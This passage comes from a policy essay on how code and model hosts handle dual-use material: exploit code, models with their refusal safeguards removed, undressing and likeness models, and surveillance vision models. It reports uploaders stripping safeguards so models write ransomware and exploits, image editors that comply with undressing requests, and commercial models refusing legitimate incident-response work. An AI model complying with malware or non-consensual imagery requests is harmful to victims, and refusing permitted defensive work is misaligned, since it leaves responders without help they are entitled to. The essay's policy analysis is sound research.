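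GitHub is stricter about npm, a service it also runs, from which programmers install software packages. It regards npm as a place for installing and running code, not for research. During the 2021 discussion, GitHub said it would remove from such services any package that imitated a legitimate one to trick people into installing it, even if a researcher had posted it as a demonstration. Someone who mistypes a package's name can run such an imitation without making the deliberate choice needed to run an exploit from a research page.

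### Applying the rule

Most exploit code is only posted on a page, and GitHub protects it. One example is Mimikatz, a tool for extracting passwords from Windows. A participant in the 2021 discussion said that it has been instrumental in getting weaknesses in Windows fixed and that basically every attacker uses it. The April draft might have banned Mimikatz because of those attacks, but the June rule does not, because the tool had a research purpose before anyone abused it.

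The same protection covers exploits for unpatched flaws. A contributor to the discussion, who said he did not speak for GitHub, read the rule as treating such an exploit like any other public disclosure. In his view, it would break the rule only if the owner posted it to support an unlawful attack. This is generous to uploaders, since anyone can call a file research, but requiring proof would mainly burden honest uploaders.

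Hosts need to take more care with code that live malware downloads. If criminals create a page only to send malicious software to infected computers, GitHub can remove it as direct support for an attack. Graham wrote his code for research, and the criminals merely take it from his page, so GitHub can require a login instead. A login separates the people a host wants to serve from those it wants to stop, as few other obstacles do. A researcher can log in within a minute, while an automatic downloader that expects an open file will fail until its owner changes it. The attackers can copy the file to another website, but Graham loses almost nothing and nobody accuses him of helping them.

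The hardest case is the one that started the dispute, an exploit for a flaw that criminals are attacking everywhere and that many server owners have not patched. Under the June rule, GitHub would probably have had to leave Jang's code online. He had published it as a warning, and nothing in the accounts of the affair suggests that malware was downloading it from his page. The emergency clause covers attacks that use GitHub to deliver code, but not attackers who read a page and write their own version. If the clause had applied, GitHub could have removed the code without first trying to put it behind a login, because Jang had posted it as a *gist*, a short file for quick sharing, and GitHub says it cannot restrict gists that way.

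So the rule gives no weight to the number of people still exposed. That is hard on the owners of those 125,000 servers, who gain nothing from a promise that research is welcome. But requiring a login would not have stopped a criminal willing to repair the code by hand, and copies were already circulating when the code was removed after six hours. Nobody in the dispute produced much evidence on whether publishing exploits causes more attacks. If publishing does cause more attacks, the proposal to delay ready-to-run versions for 30 days looks better than removing everything or leaving everything up, because it would slow down the least skilled attackers and still leave specialists with something to study.

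### Hugging Face's rule on malicious code

Hugging Face's content policy bans "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". ConductAtlas archives this clause in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* had recorded no changes as of its last capture in October 2026.

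The clause covers two very different problems. A model file can carry a virus that infects the computer of whoever opens it. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes in *Hugging Face* that the company has brought in a security firm, Protect AI, to scan for such code, and that users can see the results before they download. But a model can also be safe to open and very good at writing viruses. A scan won't detect this, because the malicious code doesn't exist until someone asks the model to write it.

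Developers usually train their models to refuse certain requests, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. People who have the weights can remove these safeguards and upload the altered model. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as altered in this way, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This is about 0.2 per cent of the 3 million models that Nvidia counted on the site in September. Because the count is based on labels, it may include models too weak to write a useful exploit and miss unlabelled models that can write one.

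Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face had removed at least one such model in early October, which its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. The same uploader still had several models on the site and described them as unrestricted or stripped of safeguards. One required users to accept conditions before downloading, and the uploader said it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Another uploader described a model as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

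Many professionals use "offensive security" to mean breaking into a client's systems with permission, so a page that uses the phrase may be aimed at them. An explicit boast about working ransomware is harder to explain, though some firms hire testers to simulate ransomware attacks. But Hugging Face has not said where it draws the line, so uploaders cannot tell what the rule forbids and nobody outside the company can tell whether it is applied evenly. GitHub had the same problem with Jang's code and responded by publishing a draft policy and debating it for a month.

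### The case for and against unlocked models

Open-weight models can write working exploits. Stokel-Walker reports a test from September in which Anthropic had one attack known flaws in web browsers, and it wrote a working exploit in 12 per cent of attempts. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one working exploit about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.88²⁰). Attempts are not independent, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, so the figure would be lower for a difficult target. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request when its safeguards were removed.

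George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, warned that open-weight models now give anyone nearly the best available capability, whatever their intentions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. But he thought that offering models with the safeguards already removed on a mass scale was different, and that someone ought to raise this with Hugging Face.

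Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says that an unlocked model is just "an answering machine". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), he maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but he is defending his own work and offers no figures there. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models are useful to professionals who investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, does not think the benefits outweigh the risks, and stresses that nobody can take a model back after releasing it.

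Hugging Face has itself been a defender hindered by safeguards against misuse. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers, so stolen passwords and other sensitive data could stay inside the company, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that this part of the story drew even more attention than the attack.

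This is good evidence for letting people download models, but weaker evidence for letting them download unlocked ones. As far as the disclosure shows, the model that helped was the developer's ordinary version. Other defenders may run into refusals that only an altered model avoids, but Hugging Face's experience doesn't show this. Andrew Arditi, a researcher who did early work on how models come to refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". According to 何, he favours looking for a middle way between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no limits left.

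### Why the active-attack test fits models badly

GitHub wrote in 2024 that it wanted to take "a similar approach" to AI tools as to exploits. The permissive part of its exploit rule applies to AI tools easily enough, but the part that allows GitHub to intervene mostly does not, because it depends on facts that model hosts rarely have.

When malware fetches an exploit from GitHub, it contains the page's address, which an investigator can find and report. But a downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, and the code it writes carries no reliable sign of where the model came from. A host that acted only against files it knew attackers were currently using would therefore almost never act against models, however many attacks the models were used in.

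Temporary restrictions also suit exploits better than models. An exploit attacks particular flaws, so it becomes less dangerous as people install the patch. A model can go on to attack other flaws, so if a host restricted one until the emergency passed, it is not clear what would end the emergency.

Models also offer defenders a different mix of benefits. A company can use one to test its own systems, much as it would use Metasploit. But every Exchange administrator could learn exactly what to fix from Jang's code, whereas they learn nothing from a general hacking model until they run it and find something. Such a model puts little pressure on anybody to patch. A beginner would also struggle to correct the errors Jang left in the code, but a capable model can correct them for the beginner.

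The test works much better for hosted demos, because the host can refuse a request for ransomware as it arrives. GitHub is also stricter with npm, because it expects more of itself where its service puts code directly onto people's machines. Hugging Face could hold its demos to a higher standard than its downloads without having to decide who counts as a researcher.

For downloads, that leaves a *purpose test* like the one Hugging Face already has, which bans files designed or advertised for misuse but allows those that merely could be misused. Staff can apply it by reading the page, and it allows most security research. But uploaders write the page, so the person whose model Hugging Face removed in October could offer the same file again under a blander title. A criminal who knows what to look for would still find it, but someone who searched for "hacking" might not.

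## Designed for misuse or merely capable of it: models that undress or imitate people

Image models provide the best evidence on how well a purpose test works, because researchers have read thousands of model pages and tried some of the tools. The misuse at issue is *non-consensual intimate imagery*, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent.

A host can apply a purpose test, which considers what a file was designed or advertised for, or a capability test, which considers only what the file can do. A capability test would be drastic, because any good image model can draw a body and any good editor can keep a face unchanged while replacing the rest of the picture. Banning those abilities would remove tools that people use to restore old photographs or try out costumes. GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai have all written narrower rules.

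### How the three hosts word their rules

GitHub proposed a rule on deepfake tools in April 2024 and took comments for 30 days. It was reacting to several well-known cases of sexual deepfakes, the bills that followed in Congress and state legislatures, and a year of major elections. The draft covered disinformation as well as intimate imagery, but the rule now in force omits disinformation. GitHub bans projects built for using AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. It also bans projects that encourage, support or even hint at such uses.

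GitHub is much stricter with deepfake projects than with exploit code. It presumes that people who post exploits mean well, but a deepfake project can break the rules merely by suggesting misuse. The difference makes sense because a defender needs a working exploit to test a server, whereas someone who studies fake nudes, perhaps to build a detector, can use pictures of consenting adults.

GitHub's staff may consider a project's configuration, marketing and documentation, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give. Configuration is probably the hardest of these to disguise. If a project's page mentions only "garment editing" but its script finds the clothing in a photograph, erases it and fills the gap with skin, a reviewer can see that in the code. A file of model weights holds only numbers, and a reviewer can't tell its purpose by reading them, so a site that hosts models depends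 much more on the words and pictures around the file.

Hugging Face's content rule bans "Sexual Content used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", and any sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, captured in May 2026. This wording easily covers pictures, but model weights are not sexual content even if they can produce it. To remove an undressing tool under this rule, staff have to read it as covering files whose output would break it. They have acted on that reading at least once. Hugging Face's *Undress_AI*, a Space that a user had uploaded, now shows a notice that it infringes the content policy.

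Sexual content as such is allowed. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders can label a model as not for all audiences, and visitors then click through a warning. An adult label alone is therefore not evidence of a breach.

In early 2025, Hugging Face also banned "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", as Hawkins and colleagues quote. Because the test was consent, the rule would have covered an adapter of an actress who is fully clothed in every sample picture. The clauses on harmful content and privacy in the 2026 capture don't repeat it. Hugging Face does reserve the right to moderate other material and promises to "hold consent as a core value" when it does, according to ConductAtlas. So its staff can still remove the adapter, but an uploader can't tell whether they will. The vaguer wording is a pity, because the company had explained in *Announcing our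 new Community Policy* that it stressed consent to avoid enabling harm and meant to cover how people's identities are represented.

Hugging Face requires uploaders to take steps to minimise the risk that anyone could use their files to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, ConductAtlas notes. The Australian regulator eSafety had warned the company that Australians were misusing models from its site to make sexual images of children, some of them real children. The rule applies whatever the uploader's purpose, so someone who means no harm can break it by doing nothing. Hugging Face has no equivalent rule for sexual images of adults.

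Civitai's rule in early 2025 was the easiest to get around. The company banned portraying real people "in any mature or suggestive context" and gave examples involving clothing, poses and body parts. But it applied the ban to the pictures on its pages, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, and did not clearly ban adapters that imitate people who had never consented. An uploader could offer an adapter that imitated an actress as long as the sample pictures were neither mature nor suggestive. If she found out about it, she could ask Civitai to take it down.

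The same file could therefore fare quite differently:

| File | GitHub | Hugging Face | Civitai, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool whose page offers to undress women | Banned | Banned, if staff read the rule as they did for Undress_AI | Explicit samples of real people banned; unclear for the tool |
| Adapter of an actress, with decent sample pictures | Allowed, unless something suggests sexual use | Banned under the early 2025 wording; unclear since | Allowed |
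| General image editor with no filter | Allowed | Allowed, if the uploader has taken steps against child abuse material | Allowed |

### Reading purpose from 35,000 pages

Hawkins and colleagues wanted to know how many models imitate real people and how many of those seem meant for sexual pictures. They began with Civitai, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity", and used the site's programming interface to collect every model with that tag. They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 times each. Four in five were tagged as LoRA adapters.

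Most models with the tag are named after the person they imitate, so the tag is a fairly reliable sign that a model imitates someone. But it is weak evidence that the person is famous. More than a thousand models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people imitated had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The researchers then looked for signs of sexual intent, which they call red flags. The clearest signs were rare. The tag "nude" appeared on 77 models and "nsfw" (not safe for work) on 46, so a host that searched for only those two tags would have caught at most 123 models, about one in 280. Vaguer tags were far more common, with "sexy" on 14.5 per cent of the models and "pornstar" on 8.6 per cent. "Sexy" may only be a comment on someone's looks. "Pornstar" describes the subject's job, and though the tag also suggests what people want the adapter for, a woman who performs in pornography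 has not agreed to appear in whatever strangers generate.

Descriptions contain better evidence, though some of it is misleading. One uploader wrote that the training pictures were explicit and that the results leaned in that direction. This is about as clear as evidence of design gets, because it concerns how the uploader made the file, not just how they advertised it. The word "porn" occurs 765 times across the descriptions, but some uploaders used it only to forbid pornographic use, without doing anything to prevent it. A word search would flag their pages along with those that promise explicit results. On Hugging Face, some uploaders' account names contained "playboy" or "hotties", which a search of model descriptions would miss.

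The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open-weight image model released in August 2024. They excluded the original models, quantized copies and little-used versions, which left 15,349. They judged each by its name and description, looking up any names they didn't recognize. About 2,080 of the models imitated identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those people appeared to be women.

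Only 257 of these models, or 12 per cent, also had names that pointed to sexual use, mostly because the subject was an adult performer. From the names of the rest, a moderator could learn who the person was but not what anyone planned to do with her likeness.

Sex is still a likely motive for much of the collection. If people had wanted these adapters mainly for film posters and jokes, men would surely make up more than 4 per cent of the subjects. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 imitated women, one imitated a man and two covered mixed groups. But a moderator has to decide about individual files, and this pattern doesn't show why any particular one was made. An adapter of a singer with non-sexual sample pictures looks the same whether a fan made it for album covers or for pornography, and the next person to download it may use it for something else.

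The researchers couldn't test the adapters without making deepfakes themselves, so they don't know how many produce nudity or how realistic the results are. Downloads are also a weak measure of harm, because one person may make thousands of pictures with a file that another never opens. The count also leaves out adapters that people trained for themselves or shared privately.

### A face from one page, a body from another

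A purpose test is also weak when people combine files. An adapter supplies a particular person's face, and the base model supplies the body. Hawkins and colleagues note that making non-consensual intimate imagery requires the ability to generate both sexual content and a recognisable person. Different uploaders can provide these two abilities. The adapter's page might show an actress in an evening dress, while the explicit model's page doesn't mention any real person. A moderator who judges each file by its own page may pass both in good faith.

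Hosts could avoid this problem by asking about consent instead of purpose. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms require uploaders of models of real people to declare whether the person agreed and supply evidence before the model goes online. They found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined on Hugging Face. Moderators would not have to guess uploaders' motives under such a rule, because everyone, including the singer's fan, would have to show that the person had agreed.

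A strict consent rule would also restrict satire. It would have removed the singing models of Xi Jinping, who would certainly not have given permission. To keep such models, a host would need an exception for political figures, and someone would have to decide who qualifies. But few popular models would need the exception. When the researchers sorted the 100 most popular "Celebrity" models by occupation, they found film and television actors, musicians, adult performers and internet personalities, plus the two mixed groups. They classed none of the individuals as politicians.

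Asking for consent would also be practical, because a small number of accounts produce much of the supply. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded "Celebrity" models. One account had uploaded 975 of these models, while almost half had uploaded only one. A host could start with the most active accounts.

Hugging Face's stricter wording probably did less to keep deepfake models off the site than uploaders' preference for Civitai did. In their closer look, Hawkins and colleagues found just under 200 such models on Hugging Face and almost 1,900 on Civitai. But after Civitai banned them in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. A rule also has to be enforced, and Hugging Face did not do so reliably even in clear cases. When reporters for Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to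 make deepfake porn* sent the company the addresses of models designed to make sexual deepfakes, it removed only some of them.

Civitai did better with a narrower ban on photorealistic depictions of minors. Hawkins and colleagues found no models built to produce them. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing another five to ten models a month. The researchers take this as a sign that proactive enforcement can work. They may be right, but they also say that people usually share this material in more restricted places, where the researchers would not have seen it.

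### Editors with no stated purpose

A moderator can tell from a likeness adapter's page whom it imitates, but an image editor works on any photograph the user supplies, so its page need not mention anyone. In *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026), Bouchaud and Semenzin examined such image editors on Hugging Face for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit.

Some of the material found in the investigation would fail any test based on purpose. A search for demos with an adult tag turned up working tools for undressing people. Users had also posted articles comparing undressing services on price, how well they preserved the victim's face and how convincing the anatomy was. Staff could remove this material after reading a paragraph. The rest of the investigation covered tools without such labels.

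The researchers first audited source code. On 25 June 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. For those that output images or video, they used a language model to search the code for *input moderation*, which checks a visitor's request or photograph before the tool runs, and *output moderation*, which checks the finished picture before the visitor sees it. Among the nearly 500 Spaces audited, they found output moderation in 3 per cent (about 15) and input moderation in none.

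Hardly any authors in the sample checked their tools' output, and most who did used a safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. If the checker finds explicit content in a generated picture, the visitor gets a message instead of the picture. Authors who use Stable Diffusion can therefore get a basic check without building one.

But an audit of code can't establish what a tool will do. A developer might have trained a model to refuse sexual requests, in which case a Space using it would need no separate filter. The language model may also have misread some of the code. So the researchers tested by hand the models behind Hugging Face's top-ranked image-editing Spaces. To avoid harming anybody, they used an artificial picture of a person, and they asked in six plain words for the same person topless. Seven of the top nine models produced the image.

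Nine models is a small sample, and one request to each doesn't show how consistently a model complies. But the researchers tested the models a visitor would meet first, rather than picking notorious ones, and they didn't need any of the usual tricks for getting around a refusal. According to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

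### What visitors asked a decoy to do

A tool that can undress people might still be used almost entirely to edit holiday photos. No collection of real requests existed, so Bouchaud and Semenzin made one by putting up their own image-editing Spaces, with no sexual branding, and recording what visitors submitted. Every visitor got a generic error message instead of a picture.

In one week the decoys drew 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The researchers had a model sort them and checked a sample by hand. They classed 73 per cent as sexual. Of those, 83 per cent were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the visitor's photograph, which works out to about 61 per cent of all submissions, or roughly 655. Of the people targeted, 95 per cent were women. About 290 submissions were for ordinary jobs, such as removing a background.

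Of the sexual requests, 6.7 per cent targeted a minor. That is about 53 in a week, or one submission in 20.

Only 3.6 per cent of the requests involved a recognisable person, whereas nearly all the popular adapters on Civitai imitate well-known people. Much of this difference is probably due to the technology. Training an adapter takes at least 20 pictures and some effort, which is worthwhile when many strangers want the same face. An editor needs only one photograph, which can come from a classmate's social media account. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. A host that polices names and tags will therefore protect actresses and singers more than private people whose pictures go through a general editor.

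The 61 per cent figure is uncertain because Bouchaud and Semenzin do not report how often their sorting model was wrong, and it is hard for anyone to tell from a photograph whether someone is 17 or 19. They also say they don't know how many of the people in the pictures were real. Some may have been artificial characters, and a few visitors may have uploaded pictures of themselves or a willing partner. The share that would have harmed a real person is smaller than 61 per cent by an unknown amount.

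The figure is also a count of submissions, not people. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't tell 600 visitors who made one request each from 60 who kept rewording theirs. Every attempt ended in an error, which gave visitors a reason to reword their requests and try again. The researchers also removed duplicates, and depending on how they did it, twenty people who all typed "remove background" might have counted as one, while people who described elaborate fantasies each counted separately.

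Visitors also choose which tool to use. Any of the big chatbots can fix an innocent photograph, but people whom the chatbots have refused must look elsewhere. Suppose 10,000 people want an ordinary edit and 200 want to undress someone. If 1 per cent of the first group and everyone in the second try an unfiltered Space, it gets 300 visitors. Two thirds of them are there to undress someone, although only 2 per cent of all the people wanted that. These numbers are invented, but they show how a general tool can end up with mostly abusive visitors without its maker doing anything to attract them.

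The researchers call their figure a lower bound because their Spaces did not advertise sexual use. That is reasonable when comparing them with Spaces that do. The figure is less certain to be a lower bound for a well-known developer's official demo, which may attract more people who just want to see what a new model can do.

The problem would be serious even if half of the 655 submissions involved artificial people, consenting adults or sorting mistakes. The other half would still amount to more than 300 attempts in a week on a few obscure pages that never worked.

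### Hugging Face's response and Senator Hassan's questions

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publishing them on 28 July. Two days later, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Her letter cites press reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and was working on it. The company reportedly added that it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform.

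Hassan asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried either measure, and what exactly had stopped it. She also asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make such images, and how many it had removed. She wanted to know how work was divided between Hugging Face, the person who runs a Space and the developer of the model, and how a victim could report a tool. She set a deadline of 20 August, but neither side appears to have published an answer.

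France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, to the media regulator Arcom and to Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

Even if Hugging Face's technical defence is true, it may not settle much. Each Space is a program that its author wrote, and one filter may well not fit them all. But the company could test the most popular editors without reading anybody's requests, just as the researchers did by hand. AI Forensics announced on 5 August on the project's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), that it had built a prototype to do this automatically. Hugging Face also had reason to foresee the misuse. A user warned in *Urgent Community Concern*, a post on the company's own forum, that Spaces lacked strict limits on explicit content and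 that people might misuse photographs of innocent people.

### When most requests are abusive

If people use a general image editor mostly to undress women, a host could arguably treat it as built for that, because the maker's intentions don't matter much to the woman in the picture. GitHub's wording leaves some room for this view, since its staff may consider any facts that indicate "a likelihood of furthering" a forbidden use, and a log full of abusive requests is such a fact.

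Taken literally, though, the idea would make the same code acceptable in March and unacceptable in June just because different people had started using it. Anyone who disliked a project could flood it with abusive requests until the host removed it, a tactic that security researchers feared with exploit code. The editor also wouldn't count as designed for abuse by Miller's standard, since there are plenty of other reasons to redraw what someone is wearing.

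The evidence is better used to establish what people know. The decoys recorded visitors' requests with no special access, so anyone who runs a Space could do the same and learn within a week what most visitors want. Once they have seen those requests, they can no longer claim not to know, whatever they built the tool for. Hugging Face can't claim that either, at least about the top-ranked editing tools, since it has read the report.

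Knowledge of this kind is a reason to try a filter before removing the tool. As an illustration with invented error rates, a filter might block 90 per cent of attempts to sexualise the person shown and wrongly block 5 per cent of ordinary requests. Among the decoys' 1,081 submissions, it would stop about 590 of the 655 attempts and turn away about 15 of the 290 people with ordinary requests. Removing the tool would stop all 655 attempts and turn away all 290 people. The filter would probably also block many of the 130 or so other sexual requests, some of them legitimate. Even so, removal would be fairer only if the filter were very bad.

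The uploader's response is then itself evidence of purpose. Hugging Face could write to the author of a popular image editor, explain what its tests had found and ask for a filter within, for example, two weeks. Most authors presumably want a working demo without trouble, and would add the filter. If an author knows that most visitors are trying to undress women and still insists on serving them, a moderator can count that choice against the tool without guessing at the author's intent. The EU's ban on undressing tools, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, similarly considers both purpose and safeguards. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban covers systems designed to make such images and also systems without reasonable safeguards against making them.

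This approach works only if the tool runs on the host's or the uploader's computers. Someone who downloads an editor can delete the safety checker, which is a few lines of code, and nobody else sees their requests.

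## Use the host cannot see: surveillance and vision models

People shown in fake nudes often see the images, because somebody posts or shares them. But a camera system that tracks people through a station produces only a log on its owner's computers, and those people may never find out about it. The owner can download the system's models from a public host without telling anyone where the cameras are.

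### One set of weights, many cameras

Computer vision is the part of AI that extracts information from pictures and video, and its basic tool is the object detector. For each frame of video, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "person" or "bicycle", and a score for how likely the label is to be right. An ordinary program then drops the boxes with low scores and acts on the rest. In a car, the program brakes if a "person" box lies ahead. In a shop, it records how long each box stays in front of a shelf. At a protest, it can alert the police when more than 50 boxes gather in a square. All three uses run the same weights and differ only in the surrounding program, which its author writes after downloading the weights and has no reason to upload.

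Other models deal specifically with people. *Re-identification* turns each picture of a person into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. An operator can compare lists from different cameras to follow a woman across a city without knowing her name. Facial recognition can supply the name. *Pose estimation* marks the positions of a person's joints, which can help a physiotherapist or flag someone who is climbing a fence. In a dense crowd, bodies overlap too much for boxes to work well, so a crowd counter can instead estimate the number of people in each small patch of the picture and add up the estimates.

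Even the more specialised models have innocent uses. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, point out that detecting attempts to fool a face scanner helps prevent fraud but may also stop journalists and activists from hiding their identity. *Recent Advances in Video Analytics for Rail Network Surveillance* covers systems for catching trespassers and for preventing suicides, both of which have to detect a person near the tracks. Sometimes the harmful use doesn't need a new program. Luca Soldaini, a researcher who has studied these links, told 404 Media in *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that police have asked for footage from self-driving cars, whose cameras are there to help them avoid hitting people.

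Specialised models may also matter less in future. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, writes that older video analytics can detect only the few kinds of object they were laboriously trained on, and often detect them poorly. Newer vision-language models accept requests in ordinary words. An operator who wants to find everyone carrying a banner could type that request into a general model, so there would be no specialised "banner detector" for a host's staff to review.

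### How much vision research feeds surveillance

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of this research ends up in surveillance. They linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, published between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025.

Six researchers first read 100 papers and 100 patents, picked at random in pairs from 2010 onwards. They went through each document line by line, including the figures, and recorded the most personal kind of data it targeted. Half of the documents had more than one reader, and the readers settled disagreements by discussion.

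| Most personal target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, for example people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of a person's life or preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

Ninety per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents dealt with data about people, and about two thirds of all the documents dealt with human bodies or body parts.

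For the full collection, the team used a list of words, noted during their reading, that signalled attention to people's bodies, surroundings or personal data. They checked each word in ten random patents and dropped unreliable ones, such as "store", which in a patent usually refers to computer memory. Any patent containing at least one remaining word counted as a surveillance patent. Of the 1990s papers cited by any patent, 50 per cent were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s the figure was 79 per cent.

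The number of these papers rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840, mostly because patenting grew. If the share had stayed at 50 per cent, the number would still have grown three and a half times.

The study's main weakness is that a patent doesn't show that anyone deployed the technology. Companies patent many things they never build, and patent lawyers tend to list every conceivable use. A citation doesn't prove that an inventor used the research either, since patents also cite earlier work to show how they differ from it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) describes the patents more cautiously, as ones that "can be used in surveillance technologies".

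Kalluri and colleagues also define surveillance very broadly, as any gathering of, or attention to, data that someone could connect to a person. A patent for emergency braking could qualify because it mentions pedestrians. They defend this breadth by arguing that the mere possibility of being watched can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. That is a fair reason to worry about cameras in a town square, but it hardly applies to a car that detects a pedestrian and discards the data a second later.

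Acharya and colleagues used a narrower definition and got a much smaller number. They trained a language model to identify the research tasks named in titles and abstracts, then counted English-language papers on six tasks that involve watching people, including face recognition, re-identification and crowd counting. About 14,000 of roughly 260,000 vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5 per cent, mentioned at least one of these tasks. They left out general tasks such as object detection, even though these can be useful for surveillance.

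The two studies cover different papers, so one figure can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other. If a host banned models for those six tasks, it would affect a small part of the field, including some rail safety and fraud prevention work, and leave up the general detectors that a surveillance system could use instead. Banning everything that Kalluri and colleagues count would leave almost nothing up.

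Searching model pages for the word "surveillance" probably wouldn't help much either. Kalluri and colleagues found that papers and patents often call people "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but its first figure has labels such as "person sitting" in tiny print. This wording is normal in the field, so researchers who use it aren't necessarily hiding anything.

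### Joseph Redmon's exit

Some researchers think intervention should come before publication. Abeba Birhane, who worked on the study, suggested that vision researchers could exercise a right to conscientious objection and cancel surveillance projects, according to Trinity College Dublin.

Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a detector that finds objects in a picture in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video. He gave away the code and the weights. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its threat to privacy.

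Two months later, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published a faster and more accurate version of YOLO. Redmon may well have been right to stop contributing, but surveillance companies still had plenty of detectors after he left. A host that deleted every copy of YOLO it held would probably achieve even less, because other people have had Redmon's early versions on their computers for years.

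### What the hosts' rules cover

Suppose a police force downloads a detector and a re-identification model and uses them to record who attends every march in a city. None of the main hosts has a rule that clearly forbids this.

GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* do not mention surveillance. They ban content that "violates the privacy of any third party", such as someone's personal information posted without consent. GitHub's *Doxxing and Invasion of Privacy* prohibits posting "personal biometric data", and GitHub may also treat photos taken without the subject's consent as an invasion of privacy. A user who uploaded the police force's pictures of marchers might therefore break the rules, but the police would not, because they publish nothing.

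Hugging Face's privacy clause, as ConductAtlas quotes it, has the same limit. It covers "Content that violates the privacy of a third party", for instance by publishing a home address, but neither it nor the clause on harmful content mentions surveillance. Anyone who objects to a model can report it, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report on a repository opens a public discussion. A marcher who is afraid of the police is unlikely to want to complain in public, even if she could find out which model they used.

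Even Roboflow, which stores datasets and models for computer vision and helps customers use them, doesn't mention surveillance or policing in its list of prohibited uses. Its *Website and Mobile Application Terms of Use Agreement*, last changed in May 2024, forbids using its sites for "any military, militia or paramilitary purposes" or for developing autonomous weapons. It also forbids users to upload biometric information covered by an Illinois privacy law. Under these terms, an army couldn't use the sites to check its lorries for rust, but a police force could use them to count protesters, provided it acted lawfully.

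Roboflow's military ban at least covers what customers do, whereas the privacy clauses of GitHub and Hugging Face cover what people post. But the ban is hard to enforce. Roboflow states in the same terms that it "has not reviewed, and cannot review" everything users post, and takes no responsibility for how that material is used. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) likewise make users solely responsible for how they use the service. Such clauses may protect a company in court, but they don't settle what it ought to do.

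### Licences that forbid a use

If hosts don't restrict surveillance, the developer of a model still can through its licence, which sets the conditions under which others may use it. Ordinary open-source licences allow any use. *Responsible AI Licences*, or RAIL, forbid particular uses, and the *OpenRAIL* versions otherwise let people use, alter and share the model freely.

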